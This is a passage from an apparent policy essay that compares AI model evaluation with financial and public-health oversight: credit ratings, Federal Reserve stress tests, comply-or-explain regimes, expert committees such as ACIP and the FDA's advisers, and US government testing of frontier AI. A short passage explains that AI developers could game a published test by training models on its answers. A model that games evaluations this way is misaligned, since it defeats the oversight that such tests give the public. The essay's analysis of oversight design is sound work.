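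State insurance regulators, whom that part of the Act doesn't cover, had already gone further by paying the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock, from 2009, to estimate losses on the mortgage securities that insurers held. This removed the issuers' influence over the evidence, and the economists Becker and Opp judged the new estimates a reasonable substitute for ratings. But the regulators also changed how they converted an estimate into a capital requirement. By 2012 insurers needed only about a fifth of the capital for these securities that would have been required under the old system. The laxer rule probably mattered more than the better evidence.

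Investors still relied on ratings after the law changed. The Act also made agencies easier to sue over ratings that issuers quoted in their offering documents, so in July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many loan-backed securities, so issuers could not sell new ones, and the SEC had to waive the requirement within days. In 2020 the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds its emergency programmes could buy.

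Issuers also still pay the agencies that rate their securities. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank did little to change this conflict of interest, and that a Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. The Act required the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to loan-backed securities. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not adopt the system.

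A legislature could repeat the 1975 rule by allowing developers to release an AI model if an accredited evaluator had passed it. The pass would be worth money to the developer however careless the test, and developers usually choose and pay their evaluators. The conflict of interest would probably be worse than it was for bonds, because there are so few frontier developers that an evaluator could hardly afford to lose one as a client. It would also be harder to detect, because investors can compare old ratings with later defaults, but nobody has a long record of AI disasters to check safety grades against. Ratings of ordinary companies, which agencies had studied for most of a century, held up much better in the crisis than ratings of new mortgage products, and frontier models are more like the mortgage products.

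Withdrawing a grade can also be difficult once the law depends on it. If hospitals could use only models with a pass, an evaluator who withdrew one over a serious flaw would force every hospital using that model to switch at once, and would have good reason to hesitate. Legislators could reduce this risk by treating a private grade as one piece of evidence for an official to consider, or by setting a date on which the rule lapses. Financial regulators added credit ratings to their rules over several decades with little debate, and needed years to remove them.

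### How a stress test sets a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, produces its own evidence. Each year it projects how large banks would fare over nine quarters in a hypothetical severe recession, using 21 linked models and data that the banks must supply. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the results have fed directly into a formula for each bank's "stress capital buffer" since 2020. A bank's capital ratio is its common equity (roughly, shareholders' money) as a share of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The buffer is the projected fall in that ratio from its starting point to its lowest point, plus the dividends the bank plans to pay over four quarters.

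Take a bank that starts at 12.0% and falls to 9.2% in the imagined recession, with planned dividends equal to 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is

(12.0 − 9.2) + 0.6 = 3.4%.

The buffer comes on top of a minimum of 4.5%, so the bank needs at least 7.9%, and the very largest banks need more. If the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer alone is $17 billion. A bank that falls below its total requirement can keep operating, but faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. No buffer can be lower than 2.5%, however well a bank does in the test.

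Officials made the important choices when they designed the recession and the models, and no official decides separately that this bank needs 3.4%. If they had assumed that mortgage defaults rise a little faster with unemployment, and this had put the low point at 8.8%, the buffer would be 3.8% and the bank would need another $2 billion. The assumption is an example of what the Red Book's committee called risk assessment policy, and the formula converts it directly into a legal duty.

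### The lawsuit and the new rules

Banks had complained for years that the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress test models secret. On 24 December 2024, the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, and four other business groups sued the Federal Reserve. They supported stress tests in general and did not ask the court to end them (Bloomberg Government, *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*, 2024). In its complaint, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) argued that the models and the hypothetical recessions have the force of law because they determine capital requirements, so the Federal Reserve had to publish them and invite comments before using them. It also called the models a form of "secret law" that denied banks fair notice.

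The formula gave this argument much of its strength. If the test results had only informed discussions between examiners and a bank, the banks would have found it harder to show that a model was a binding rule, for much the same reason that tobacco companies could not challenge a scientific report as final agency action. The Federal Reserve seems to have recognised the risk, since it announced changes to the tests the day before the suit. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (December 2024)* (2024) described the announcement as an apparent acknowledgement of some of the same legal concerns, though the firm represented the banks.

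In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations and coefficients of its stress test models, along with the reasons for its choices. It proposed to invite comments each year on the imagined recession and on any material change to the models, and to answer substantive comments before making a change. In February 2026 it voted to leave banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that took the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dissented, objecting that this froze the buffers "at outdated levels" (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

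The 2026 stress test went ahead but did not affect any bank's capital buffer. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would together lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the governors adopted the new system on 30 September by six votes to one; Barr voted against it.

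In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 reports that from 2028 each bank's buffer will be based on the average of its last two tests, and that the Federal Reserve expects this to help halve the yearly swings in requirements. That is plausible. If the example bank scored 2.6% last year and 3.4% this year, its buffer would be 3.0%. Next year's result would replace the 2.6%, and the average would move by half the difference between those two results. If yearly results vary at random around a steady level, this halves the typical change. But if a bank has become riskier, its buffer takes two years to catch up.

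### Whether to keep the test secret

Banks can game a stress test if they know the model behind it. Suppose that two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a severe recession, but the published model projects 6% for one and only 4% for the other. A bank that moves $50 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected losses by $1 billion without becoming any safer. Ignoring tax effects, this would lower the example bank's buffer from 3.4% to 3.2%. Other banks could use the same model to make the same move, so the whole system would hold more of the loans whose risks the model underestimates. The Federal Reserve acknowledged this danger in its proposal but did not estimate the size of the effect.

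Barr (2025) added in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that comments would push capital requirements down, because banks would object to every assumption that cost them money and keep quiet about the generous ones. Barr thought this had already started. The proposed changes to the models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve expected a new model of bank revenues to offset most of that, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new model relies on estimates from the banking industry. There will be no good evidence on who was right until the new models have been used to set capital buffers for several years.

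Comment periods can also leave a model out of date. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back much of the American mortgage market, wrote the details of their stress test into a public rule. Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator never updated the model's equations as lending changed. Both companies were still passing in mid-2008, a few months before the government had to take them over. The case supports Barr's worry about slow revision more than the worry about gaming, because the model would have failed even if the companies had never seen it.

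Supporters of disclosure point out that keeping a stress-test model secret hides its mistakes as well as the information banks could use to game it. The Bank Policy Institute argued that if gaming works, the model must contain an error that outside experts could help correct. Disclosure also helps banks plan, because they know how a new business will affect their requirements, and it lets investors check what a result means. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quoted another response to the gaming argument in its coverage, which is that examiners can watch for suspicious shifts in a bank's portfolio and respond. This would work for a single bank making an obvious move. It is less convincing when many banks gradually shift the same way and each has a defensible reason, and correcting the model now takes another round of comments.

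Regulators could keep the test flexible without making secret law if they stopped using it to set requirements. Barr has favoured making the tests non-binding and raising minimum capital instead, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, has similarly argued for using the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The European Central Bank uses stress tests partly to set capital "guidance", which banks are expected to meet, but they don't face automatic limits on dividends if they fall short. Banks might take a non-binding test less seriously, though a higher fixed minimum would protect against some of that. The higher minimum would also cost safer banks more than a requirement tailored to their risks, which may be why the industry fought for a better test instead of a simpler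 rule.

AI developers can game a known test more directly than banks can, by training a model on the answers. But AI testers can publish their method without revealing the questions. The institute in the invented test could publish the kinds of task it uses, the number of runs, the scoring and the threshold, while keeping the practice network secret. Independent reviewers could inspect the hidden tasks in confidence. The Federal Reserve can separate the two less easily because its models are the scoring rule. If Congress made release depend on a score from the US testing centre, developers would probably adopt the banks' argument and demand a say in the scoring.

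The stress capital buffer is a poor template for AI in other ways. It adjusts smoothly, so a small error in the stress-test model leads to a small error in the capital requirement, whereas releasing an AI model is closer to a yes-or-no decision. Averaging results across years would also be dangerous, because a cautious result for last year's AI model is weak evidence about this year's. And the Federal Reserve has detailed data on millions of loans, including many that went bad in real recessions. A formula that turned 6 successes in 10 runs into a three-month delay would have no comparable data behind it, so for now an official should make that judgment and explain it.

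### Comply or explain in practice

Financial authorities have also tried to give advice some force without making it law. British companies have used "comply or explain" since 1992, when a committee under Adrian Cadbury wrote a code on how boards should work. Listed companies had to follow the code or tell shareholders why not. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied 245 large companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance rose over time. But companies that departed from the code often gave a standard, uninformative reason, and some gave none. The rule depended on shareholders to object, but few seemed to mind a bad explanation if profits were good.

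The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for threats to the EU's whole financial system, uses a stricter version of "comply or explain". Since 2011 it has been able to send warnings and recommendations to EU bodies, governments and national regulators, though it can't give them orders. The ESRB grades the recipients' replies and can record an explanation as insufficient.

The results have been mixed and often slow. In 2011 the ESRB recommended that every member state designate an authority to oversee the stability of its financial system, with laws in force by mid-2013. Most did so within a few years, but Italy created its committee only at the end of 2023. In 2016 the ESRB warned Austria about risky mortgage lending. Austria introduced binding limits on borrowers in August 2022, six months after the ESRB published a formal recommendation and just as rising interest rates were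 ending the housing boom. In 2019 the ESRB recommended that the Netherlands lower the maximum mortgage, but Dutch buyers can still borrow the full value of a home. The Dutch government had a reason not to lower the limit, since doing so would have kept some young buyers out of the market. Comply or explain is designed to leave such choices to elected governments.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can recommend action to Britain's two main financial regulators, and can require them to comply or explain why they haven't. It can also order them to act, but only with tools that the Treasury has specified and Parliament has approved, such as limits on large mortgages or on how far banks fund themselves with debt. In June 2014 the committee recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income should make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. The bank regulator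 had a rule in place by October. In 2015 the committee gained the power to direct the regulators on mortgage limits, but it kept the existing recommendation. That same year it directed the bank regulator to impose a minimum ratio of capital to total assets.

Britain's regulators appear to have followed the committee's recommendations far more readily than governments have followed the ESRB's. The committee's power to direct may be part of the reason, since refusing a recommendation makes little sense if an order might follow. But the heads of both regulators also sit on the committee, so they are partly agreeing to advice they helped to write, and the bank regulator is part of the Bank of England. The mortgage limit was also easy to accept, because most lenders were well below it in 2014. National central bank governors sit on the ESRB's board too, but many of its recommendations need action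 from ministers or parliaments, who have no seat on the board.

A British AI committee could copy the Financial Policy Committee's division between broad advice and narrow orders. Parliament might let it make recommendations about any AI risk but limit its orders to further tests or a delay of up to three months. The committee could speak freely about new dangers without gaining open-ended power over the industry. But the Financial Policy Committee works through regulators that already have staff, expertise and legal powers over banks. Britain has no such regulator for frontier models, so an AI committee would have nobody to direct.

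An AI governance body could address recommendations to developers themselves, but a company has more to gain from a vague explanation than a regulator does. Grading the replies, as the ESRB does, would help and would be easy to add to existing arrangements. For example, if the EU's AI Office gave the Scientific Panel its reasons for closing an alert, the panel could say whether those reasons addressed its evidence.

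### A study for a body deciding whom to regulate

Research can provoke as much resistance as a recommendation when people know what decision it might lead to. Dodd-Frank created the Office of Financial Research within the US Treasury to supply data and analysis to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the economy. While considering whether to do this to asset managers, which invest other people's money, the council asked the office to study them.

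In September 2013 the office published *Asset Management and Financial Stability*, which described how fund managers might spread a crisis, for instance if they all bought the same risky assets or had to sell quickly because clients wanted their money back. It did not recommend supervising any company, but asset managers treated it as the first step towards regulation and attacked its data and reasoning. Their best point was that a manager doesn't own its clients' investments. If a fund loses $10 billion, its investors bear the loss, so a large manager may be much less likely to fail than a bank of the same size. The SEC, which regulates asset managers and has a seat on the council, took the unusual step of inviting public comments on the study.

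In July 2014 the council told its staff to concentrate on the industry's products and activities, and it never placed an asset manager under the Federal Reserve. Outsiders can't easily tell whether its members had accepted the criticism or given way to lobbying. Later events supported part of the study. In March 2020 investors withdrew record sums from American bond funds, and the funds' asset sales added to the market turmoil until the Federal Reserve stepped in. But that danger came from many funds' promise of quick withdrawals, not from the size of particular managers, so it fits the council's change of direction better than the plan to pick out individual companies.

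The office had separate staff and a director appointed by the President, but the industry still did not believe that it was only describing risks. The council had requested the study for a pending decision and had not publicly settled what would make an asset manager dangerous enough to regulate. Readers therefore had to guess how much each finding would count in that decision, and companies had strong reason to contest every one.

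The EU's Scientific Panel could face the same problem when it sends an alert about a model below the AI Act's computing threshold, because the Commission may respond by placing extra duties on the provider. The panel is better placed in one respect, since the Act already lists criteria for designating such a model. It could also let the provider check the facts in a draft, as long as the panel kept control of the conclusions and published any changes it made in response. The provider would still have reason to dispute an unfavourable result, but it could not complain that it had no chance to correct factual errors.

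## Expert committees and decision-makers in public health

Asset managers fought a study because regulators might act on it. Farmers, drug companies and insurers have similar reasons to care what expert committees in public health conclude. Politicians can set aside the opinions of some of these committees, but US law requires insurers to pay for what others recommend. In 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced every member of one committee whose recommendations insurers must cover, and a federal judge later suspended most of the replacements.

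### Mad cow disease and the farm ministry

British government vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in November 1986. This fatal brain disease spread through feed containing the remains of other cattle. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible both for supporting farmers and for much of food safety. For about six months in 1987, it restricted what its vets could tell outsiders about the disease, largely because it feared harm to exports. It did not ask the government's Chief Medical Officer for advice until March 1988.

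In February 1989 a working party of four scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, concluded that the risk to people from BSE was remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong. Ministers and officials quoted the reassurance for years and mostly left out the warning. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease from BSE. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

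A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found no policy of favouring producers and concluded that the government had not lied, although critics often cite the affair as proof that the ministry put farmers' interests ahead of consumers'. Officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing panic. The inquiry criticised them for acting late, enforcing the rules poorly, and treating Southwood's provisional opinion as settled science.

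The BSE case is therefore weaker evidence for separating the roles than many people think. A separate food agency would have received the same advice from Southwood's group and might have made the same mistake. But it would have had no exports to protect, and so less reason to keep vets quiet or drop the warning. Southwood later said his group had not proposed a ban on cattle brains in food because it expected the ministry to refuse. If so, the ministry's interests influenced the advice while the group was still preparing it.

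Britain opened a Food Standards Agency in April 2000, before the inquiry reported. The agency can publish its advice to ministers. It has no duty to promote farming, so Britain separated safety from promotion, as the US Congress had done with nuclear power. But the agency both assesses risks and helps to manage them, which keeps evidence and advice in the same body.

### Assessment in Parma, decisions in Brussels

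The EU went further by assigning risk assessment and decision-making to different institutions, a kind of separation that the Red Book's committee had advised against in the United States. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), created in 2002, assesses risks from food, animal feed and pesticides, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow. EU law lets these decision-makers weigh matters such as cost, ethics and tradition alongside EFSA's opinion, but under *Pfizer* they need equally rigorous scientific reasons to reject its scientific findings.

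In practice, politicians have often avoided deciding. National governments vote on whether to allow each genetically modified crop in food or feed, and for years they produced no qualified majority for or against. The decision then fell to the Commission, which approved crops that EFSA had judged safe. EFSA's opinion was formally only evidence, but it settled the outcome because the governments would not take a position.

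EFSA is separate from politicians but still depends on companies for evidence. A company that wants to sell a pesticide commissions and pays for most of the safety studies that EFSA reviews. In 2012 the EU's auditors found that EFSA and three other agencies did not manage conflicts of interest adequately. Since March 2021 companies have had to register their safety studies before starting them, and failing to register a study can delay an application. This makes it harder to hide unfavourable results. AI developers and testers face no comparable rule.

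### Two answers about glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 a joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's food agency, whose work supports the Codex standards on pesticide residues, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. The WHO seemed to many readers to have contradicted itself.

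The two groups had answered different questions. IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. The joint meeting assessed risk, which also depends on how much of the substance people take in. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in one in 1,000 people who spray it for decades and one in 100 million who eat the crops. IARC could rightly list it as a carcinogen while the joint meeting rightly called the food safe. IARC's categories also reflect the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, so processed meat is in the same top category as tobacco.

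The distinction between hazard and risk explains much less of the dispute between IARC and EFSA, who also disagreed about the science. In November 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard, and IARC had also assessed hazard. IARC had relied on published studies, including some of commercial weedkillers that mix glyphosate with other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself and also used companies' unpublished studies. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently. Nearly a hundred scientists wrote to the European Commission to object to EFSA's conclusion. EU law requires EFSA to work with other EU or national bodies to explain such disagreements, but this requirement doesn't cover IARC because it is an international body.

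The legal effect of each finding depended on which body a law referred to. California requires warnings about chemicals that IARC classifies as carcinogens, so the state listed glyphosate in 2017 without making its own assessment. A federal appeals court ruled against the warnings in 2023. The same year, the European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years, in line with EFSA's assessment, after national governments again failed to agree.

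In AI testing, a result of 6 in 10 is closer to a finding of hazard, so a law that banned a model's release based on that result alone would have the same weakness as California's rule.

### Drug approvals and the FDA's advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and it asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult cases. The committees vote in public, but the FDA can reject their advice. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency must either consult a committee or explain in its decision why it didn't.

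Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 FDA committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The agency departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in about three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers. Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. There the FDA appears more lenient, approving about 97% of drugs after a favourable vote and about a third after an unfavourable one. Part of the difference is probably due to timing, because Daval and colleagues followed the drugs until late 2022, and the FDA may first refuse a drug and then approve it when the company supplies more data.

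We can't tell from either study how much the committees influenced the FDA. The agency may agree with its advisers simply because both have read the same trial results. It also chooses which drugs to send to a committee and writes the questions.

The choice of questions mattered for aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed to be failing, but after further analysis it reported a benefit in one. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

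The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because aducanumab clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee about this argument, and an official had said at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way. Three committee members resigned. Congressional investigators later criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the committee.

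After the approval, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in April 2022 to cover aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Medicare made its own assessment, but the committee's public vote had given other institutions a reason to be sceptical. A later trial found that a similar drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline, which gave some support to the FDA's argument about amyloid. The FDA's choice to change the basis for its decision without going back to the committee is harder to defend.

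### The 2022 mpox emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty among nearly all countries, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". An expert emergency committee gives advice first. On 21 July 2022 the committee discussed mpox, a viral disease then spreading mainly among men who have sex with men. Nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

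The members disagreed less about the facts than about how to respond to them. In a month, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000. Opponents of a declaration pointed out that the disease was seldom severe and had stayed largely within one group, and some feared that a declaration would add to stigma. Some supporters cited a moral duty to use every available tool. The treaty defines an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries by spreading and may need a coordinated response, and it doesn't mention stigma. The committee's vote therefore combined a finding about whether the outbreak met that definition with the members' opinions about whether a declaration would do good. Tedros, who answers to the WHO's member states, was better suited to make the second judgement.

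The WHO published the arguments on both sides, so governments could see what Tedros had overruled. The declaration required little of them, because a Director-General can only issue non-binding recommendations. However, countries that impose much heavier restrictions on travel or trade than recommended must give the WHO their reasons. Cases began to fall within weeks, but vaccination and changes in behaviour had already started, so it is hard to attribute the fall to the declaration.

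A Director-General can also use a divided committee as a reason to wait. When the committee split over Covid-19 on 23 January 2020, Tedros already had the legal power to declare an emergency, but he waited a week, until the committee had met again.

### When insurers must follow the advice

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteer experts who grade services such as cancer screening. It began in 1984 as a purely advisory body. Since the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most insurers have had to cover any service it grades A or B at no cost to the patient. By 2025, this requirement applied to more than 40 services. Insurers have at least a year after a new grade is issued before they must cover the service.

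The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has a similar role for vaccines. Its recommendations help determine what private insurers cover, what public insurance covers for poor people and veterans, and which vaccines the government buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them. But the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) must adopt a recommendation before insurers have to follow it. Directors usually adopted the committee's recommendations, though in September 2021 Rochelle Walensky recommended Covid-19 boosters for workers at high risk of exposure after the committee had voted 9–6 against doing so.

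The decision-makers in these cases can all reject advice, but they differ in what happens if they do nothing.

| Adviser | Decision-maker | Result if the decision-maker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, on a new pesticide | The Commission, with national governments | The pesticide stays off the market |
| FDA committee, on a new drug | The FDA | The drug stays off the market |
| WHO emergency committee | The Director-General | There is no declared emergency |
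| ACIP, on a new vaccine | The CDC director | Insurers do not have to cover the vaccine |
| Preventive Services Task Force, giving an A or B | The health secretary | Insurers must cover the service after the waiting period |

The Task Force's grades are the most tightly tied to a decision, because a secretary has to act to stop one.

### Kennedy v. Braidwood

Braidwood Management, a company with about 70 employees, did not want to cover some of the services. It joined other employers and individuals in challenging how the government appointed the Task Force. Under the US Constitution, the President must nominate senior ("principal") officers and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a superior. The Senate had not confirmed any member of the Task Force.

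In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), six Supreme Court justices upheld the appointments. Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that the members only gave advice before 2010, so they were not officers then. They became officers once their grades began to bind insurers. The government had not noticed the change, and a subordinate official kept choosing the members until 2023, when the lawsuit led the secretary to reappoint them.

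Kavanaugh reasoned that the members were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will, and could review a grade during the waiting period and stop it from taking effect. The law calls the Task Force "independent" and says its members should be free of political pressure "to the extent practicable". The majority interpreted independence mainly as freedom from the universities, hospitals and associations that the members came from. At most, it meant that members could draft their recommendations freely before the secretary reviewed them.

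Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress had never clearly given the secretary the power to appoint the members. The majority had found that power by combining a 1999 law, which let an agency director "convene" the Task Force, with a 1966 plan that transferred the director's functions to the secretary. Thomas thought Congress had wanted medical experts to judge the evidence without the secretary's supervision. But the Task Force would not have been free from politics under his reading either, because he thought the President could dismiss its members at will.

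The ruling protected free coverage of the services. If the challengers had won, other employers and insurers could have used the decision to contest grades issued since 2010. But the members' grades kept their legal force only because a politician could overrule or dismiss the members. Within two weeks of the ruling, Kennedy's department called off the Task Force's July meeting.

### The replacement of ACIP

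Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines before taking office, had already replaced ACIP's members by then. In May 2025 he ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, without consulting the committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he named the first replacements. He said that he wanted to restore public trust and that the old committee had conflicts of interest. The complaint about conflicts was out of date, since researchers who studied members' disclosures found that the share reporting one had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

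The new committee voted to end the use of a mercury-based preservative in flu vaccines. It also withdrew the routine recommendation for Covid-19 vaccines and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8–3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, up to parents if the mother had tested negative. The CDC adopted all three changes. On 5 January 2026, its head, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. He was responding to a presidential memorandum and did not involve ACIP, even though Kennedy had chosen its members.

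The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the three votes and 13 of the committee's 15 appointments until the court could decide the whole case. The government had argued that the schedule was only a set of recommendations. In his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Murphy answered that the schedule affected insurance coverage and doctors' legal liability, so a court could review it under *Bennett*. He cited Kennedy's own warning that doctors who departed from the CDC's list could lose their protection from lawsuits.

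Murphy also held that the CDC had to consider ACIP's recommendations before it changed the schedule, because several laws on insurance and vaccine purchases refer to ACIP by name. Those references would be pointless if the CDC could act without consulting the committee. The government's lawyer had argued that the agency had much more freedom, telling Murphy that judges could not review even a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles.

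Murphy blocked the appointments under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to have balanced membership. He reviewed the appointees one by one and described some as "distinctly unqualified", as Raymond reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government appealed the ruling on the appointments, but not the suspension of the January schedule or the votes.

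Both sides had to take awkward positions on what kind of body ACIP was. The medical groups called it primarily advisory, because otherwise the rule on balance might not apply, but their case also depended on the legal effects of its advice. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued for the government that the appointments had no legal consequences, since ACIP's advice binds nobody until the CDC director adopts it. They also told the court that ACIP's recommendations "anchor the national immunization system" and that the country urgently needed the committee back. Both descriptions of ACIP are accurate, so courts find mixed arrangements like this one hard to classify.

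The government's objection to the remedy is stronger. It argued that Judge Murphy should suspend only enough appointments to restore balance. He suspended 13, including people he had not found unqualified, because he thought the whole selection process was tainted. If judges routinely examine advisers' credentials, they may end up choosing the experts themselves. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron of the appeals court said that the order did not explain why the law authorised blocking the appointees. No ruling had been reported by early December.

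ACIP has had too few members to vote. Raymond reported in October that the committee had not met since Murphy's order and had cancelled two meetings. The older vaccine schedule remains in force, but the committee can't add newly licensed vaccines to it, so the federal rule doesn't require insurers to cover them.

Other institutions have partly taken over ACIP's role. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule, and California changed its law in 2025 so that coverage there no longer depends on the new committee's votes. The main association of US health insurers promised that its members would cover every vaccine on the September 2025 list until the end of 2026. ACIP still has a role in federal law, but many doctors and several states now follow advice from other bodies.

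### Whether legal force or weak appointment rules were to blame

The legal force of ACIP's votes may have made the committee worth capturing. A secretary who doubts a vaccine gains more from controlling a committee if its votes affect what insurers pay for. The Task Force's history fits this explanation, because Braidwood had little reason to sue over its appointments until its grades cost employers money. But legal force might have done little harm under stronger appointment rules. Kennedy could dismiss 17 experts in a day, and nobody outside the executive branch had to approve their successors.

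Governments also purge committees whose advice has no legal force, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did in January 2025 when it dismissed every member of two scientific advisory committees. And a committee's recommendations can have legal force for years without anyone capturing the committee. In England, the health secretary has had to carry out certain recommendations of Britain's vaccine committee since 2009, provided they are cost-effective, and no minister has replaced its members wholesale. However, that committee has not faced a health secretary who opposed vaccines, so its rules may protect it no better than ACIP's did.

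Fixed terms would have slowed Kennedy down. His department said that the previous administration had appointed 13 of the 17 members in 2024 and that, without the dismissals, the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. If members served evenly staggered four-year terms, about four seats would open each year, and a new administration could fill nine, a majority, in a little over two years. Even staggering would also stop an outgoing administration from filling most of the committee just before it left. But a secretary who waited would still get a majority, so Congress would also need to restrict who could serve, for instance by having scientific academies nominate candidates.

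American law makes it difficult to give experts' recommendations legal force while protecting the experts from dismissal, as *Braidwood* and then *Trump v. Slaughter* showed. Congress probably has more room to protect ACIP's members, because their advice takes effect only if the CDC director adopts it. This suggests that better appointment rules are the more promising reform, but courts will probably uphold them only if an official still makes the final decision.

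Removing ACIP's legal force altogether would also have a drawback. If the January schedule had carried no legal consequences, the medical groups would probably have lost in court, as the tobacco companies did over the report on second-hand smoke.

Congress could instead make the law depend less on who sits on the committee. For example, it could require insurers to keep covering a vaccine until the CDC had published scientific reasons for dropping it and independent reviewers had examined them. A law that let developers release any AI model a committee had cleared would need a similar safeguard, because a government in a hurry could appoint members who would clear every model.

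## How voluntary AI testing in the United States came to affect releases

Congress has given legal force to some recommendations of the vaccine committee ACIP, but never to a government test of an AI model. Even so, in June 2026 the US government issued an order that led one leading developer to switch off its two most capable models, and it persuaded another to limit a new model to about 20 companies. Ten days before the first of these events, President Trump had signed an order that called government testing of AI models voluntary. Published documents show what the government ordered, but the main sources for its reasons and for much of what followed are unnamed officials.

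### A small centre without powers

*‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have had public agreements since 2024 with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. Neither developers nor other officials have to act on its results.

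The centre had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much. The American centre still employs some of the government's best technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for the models in the June disputes list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

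In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. The administration and Anthropic were already in a legal fight, and in February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, is now also the centre's acting director.

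### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying, decides which models are covered after consulting several other officials. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process.

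Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The aim is to let the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals can use the model against them. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

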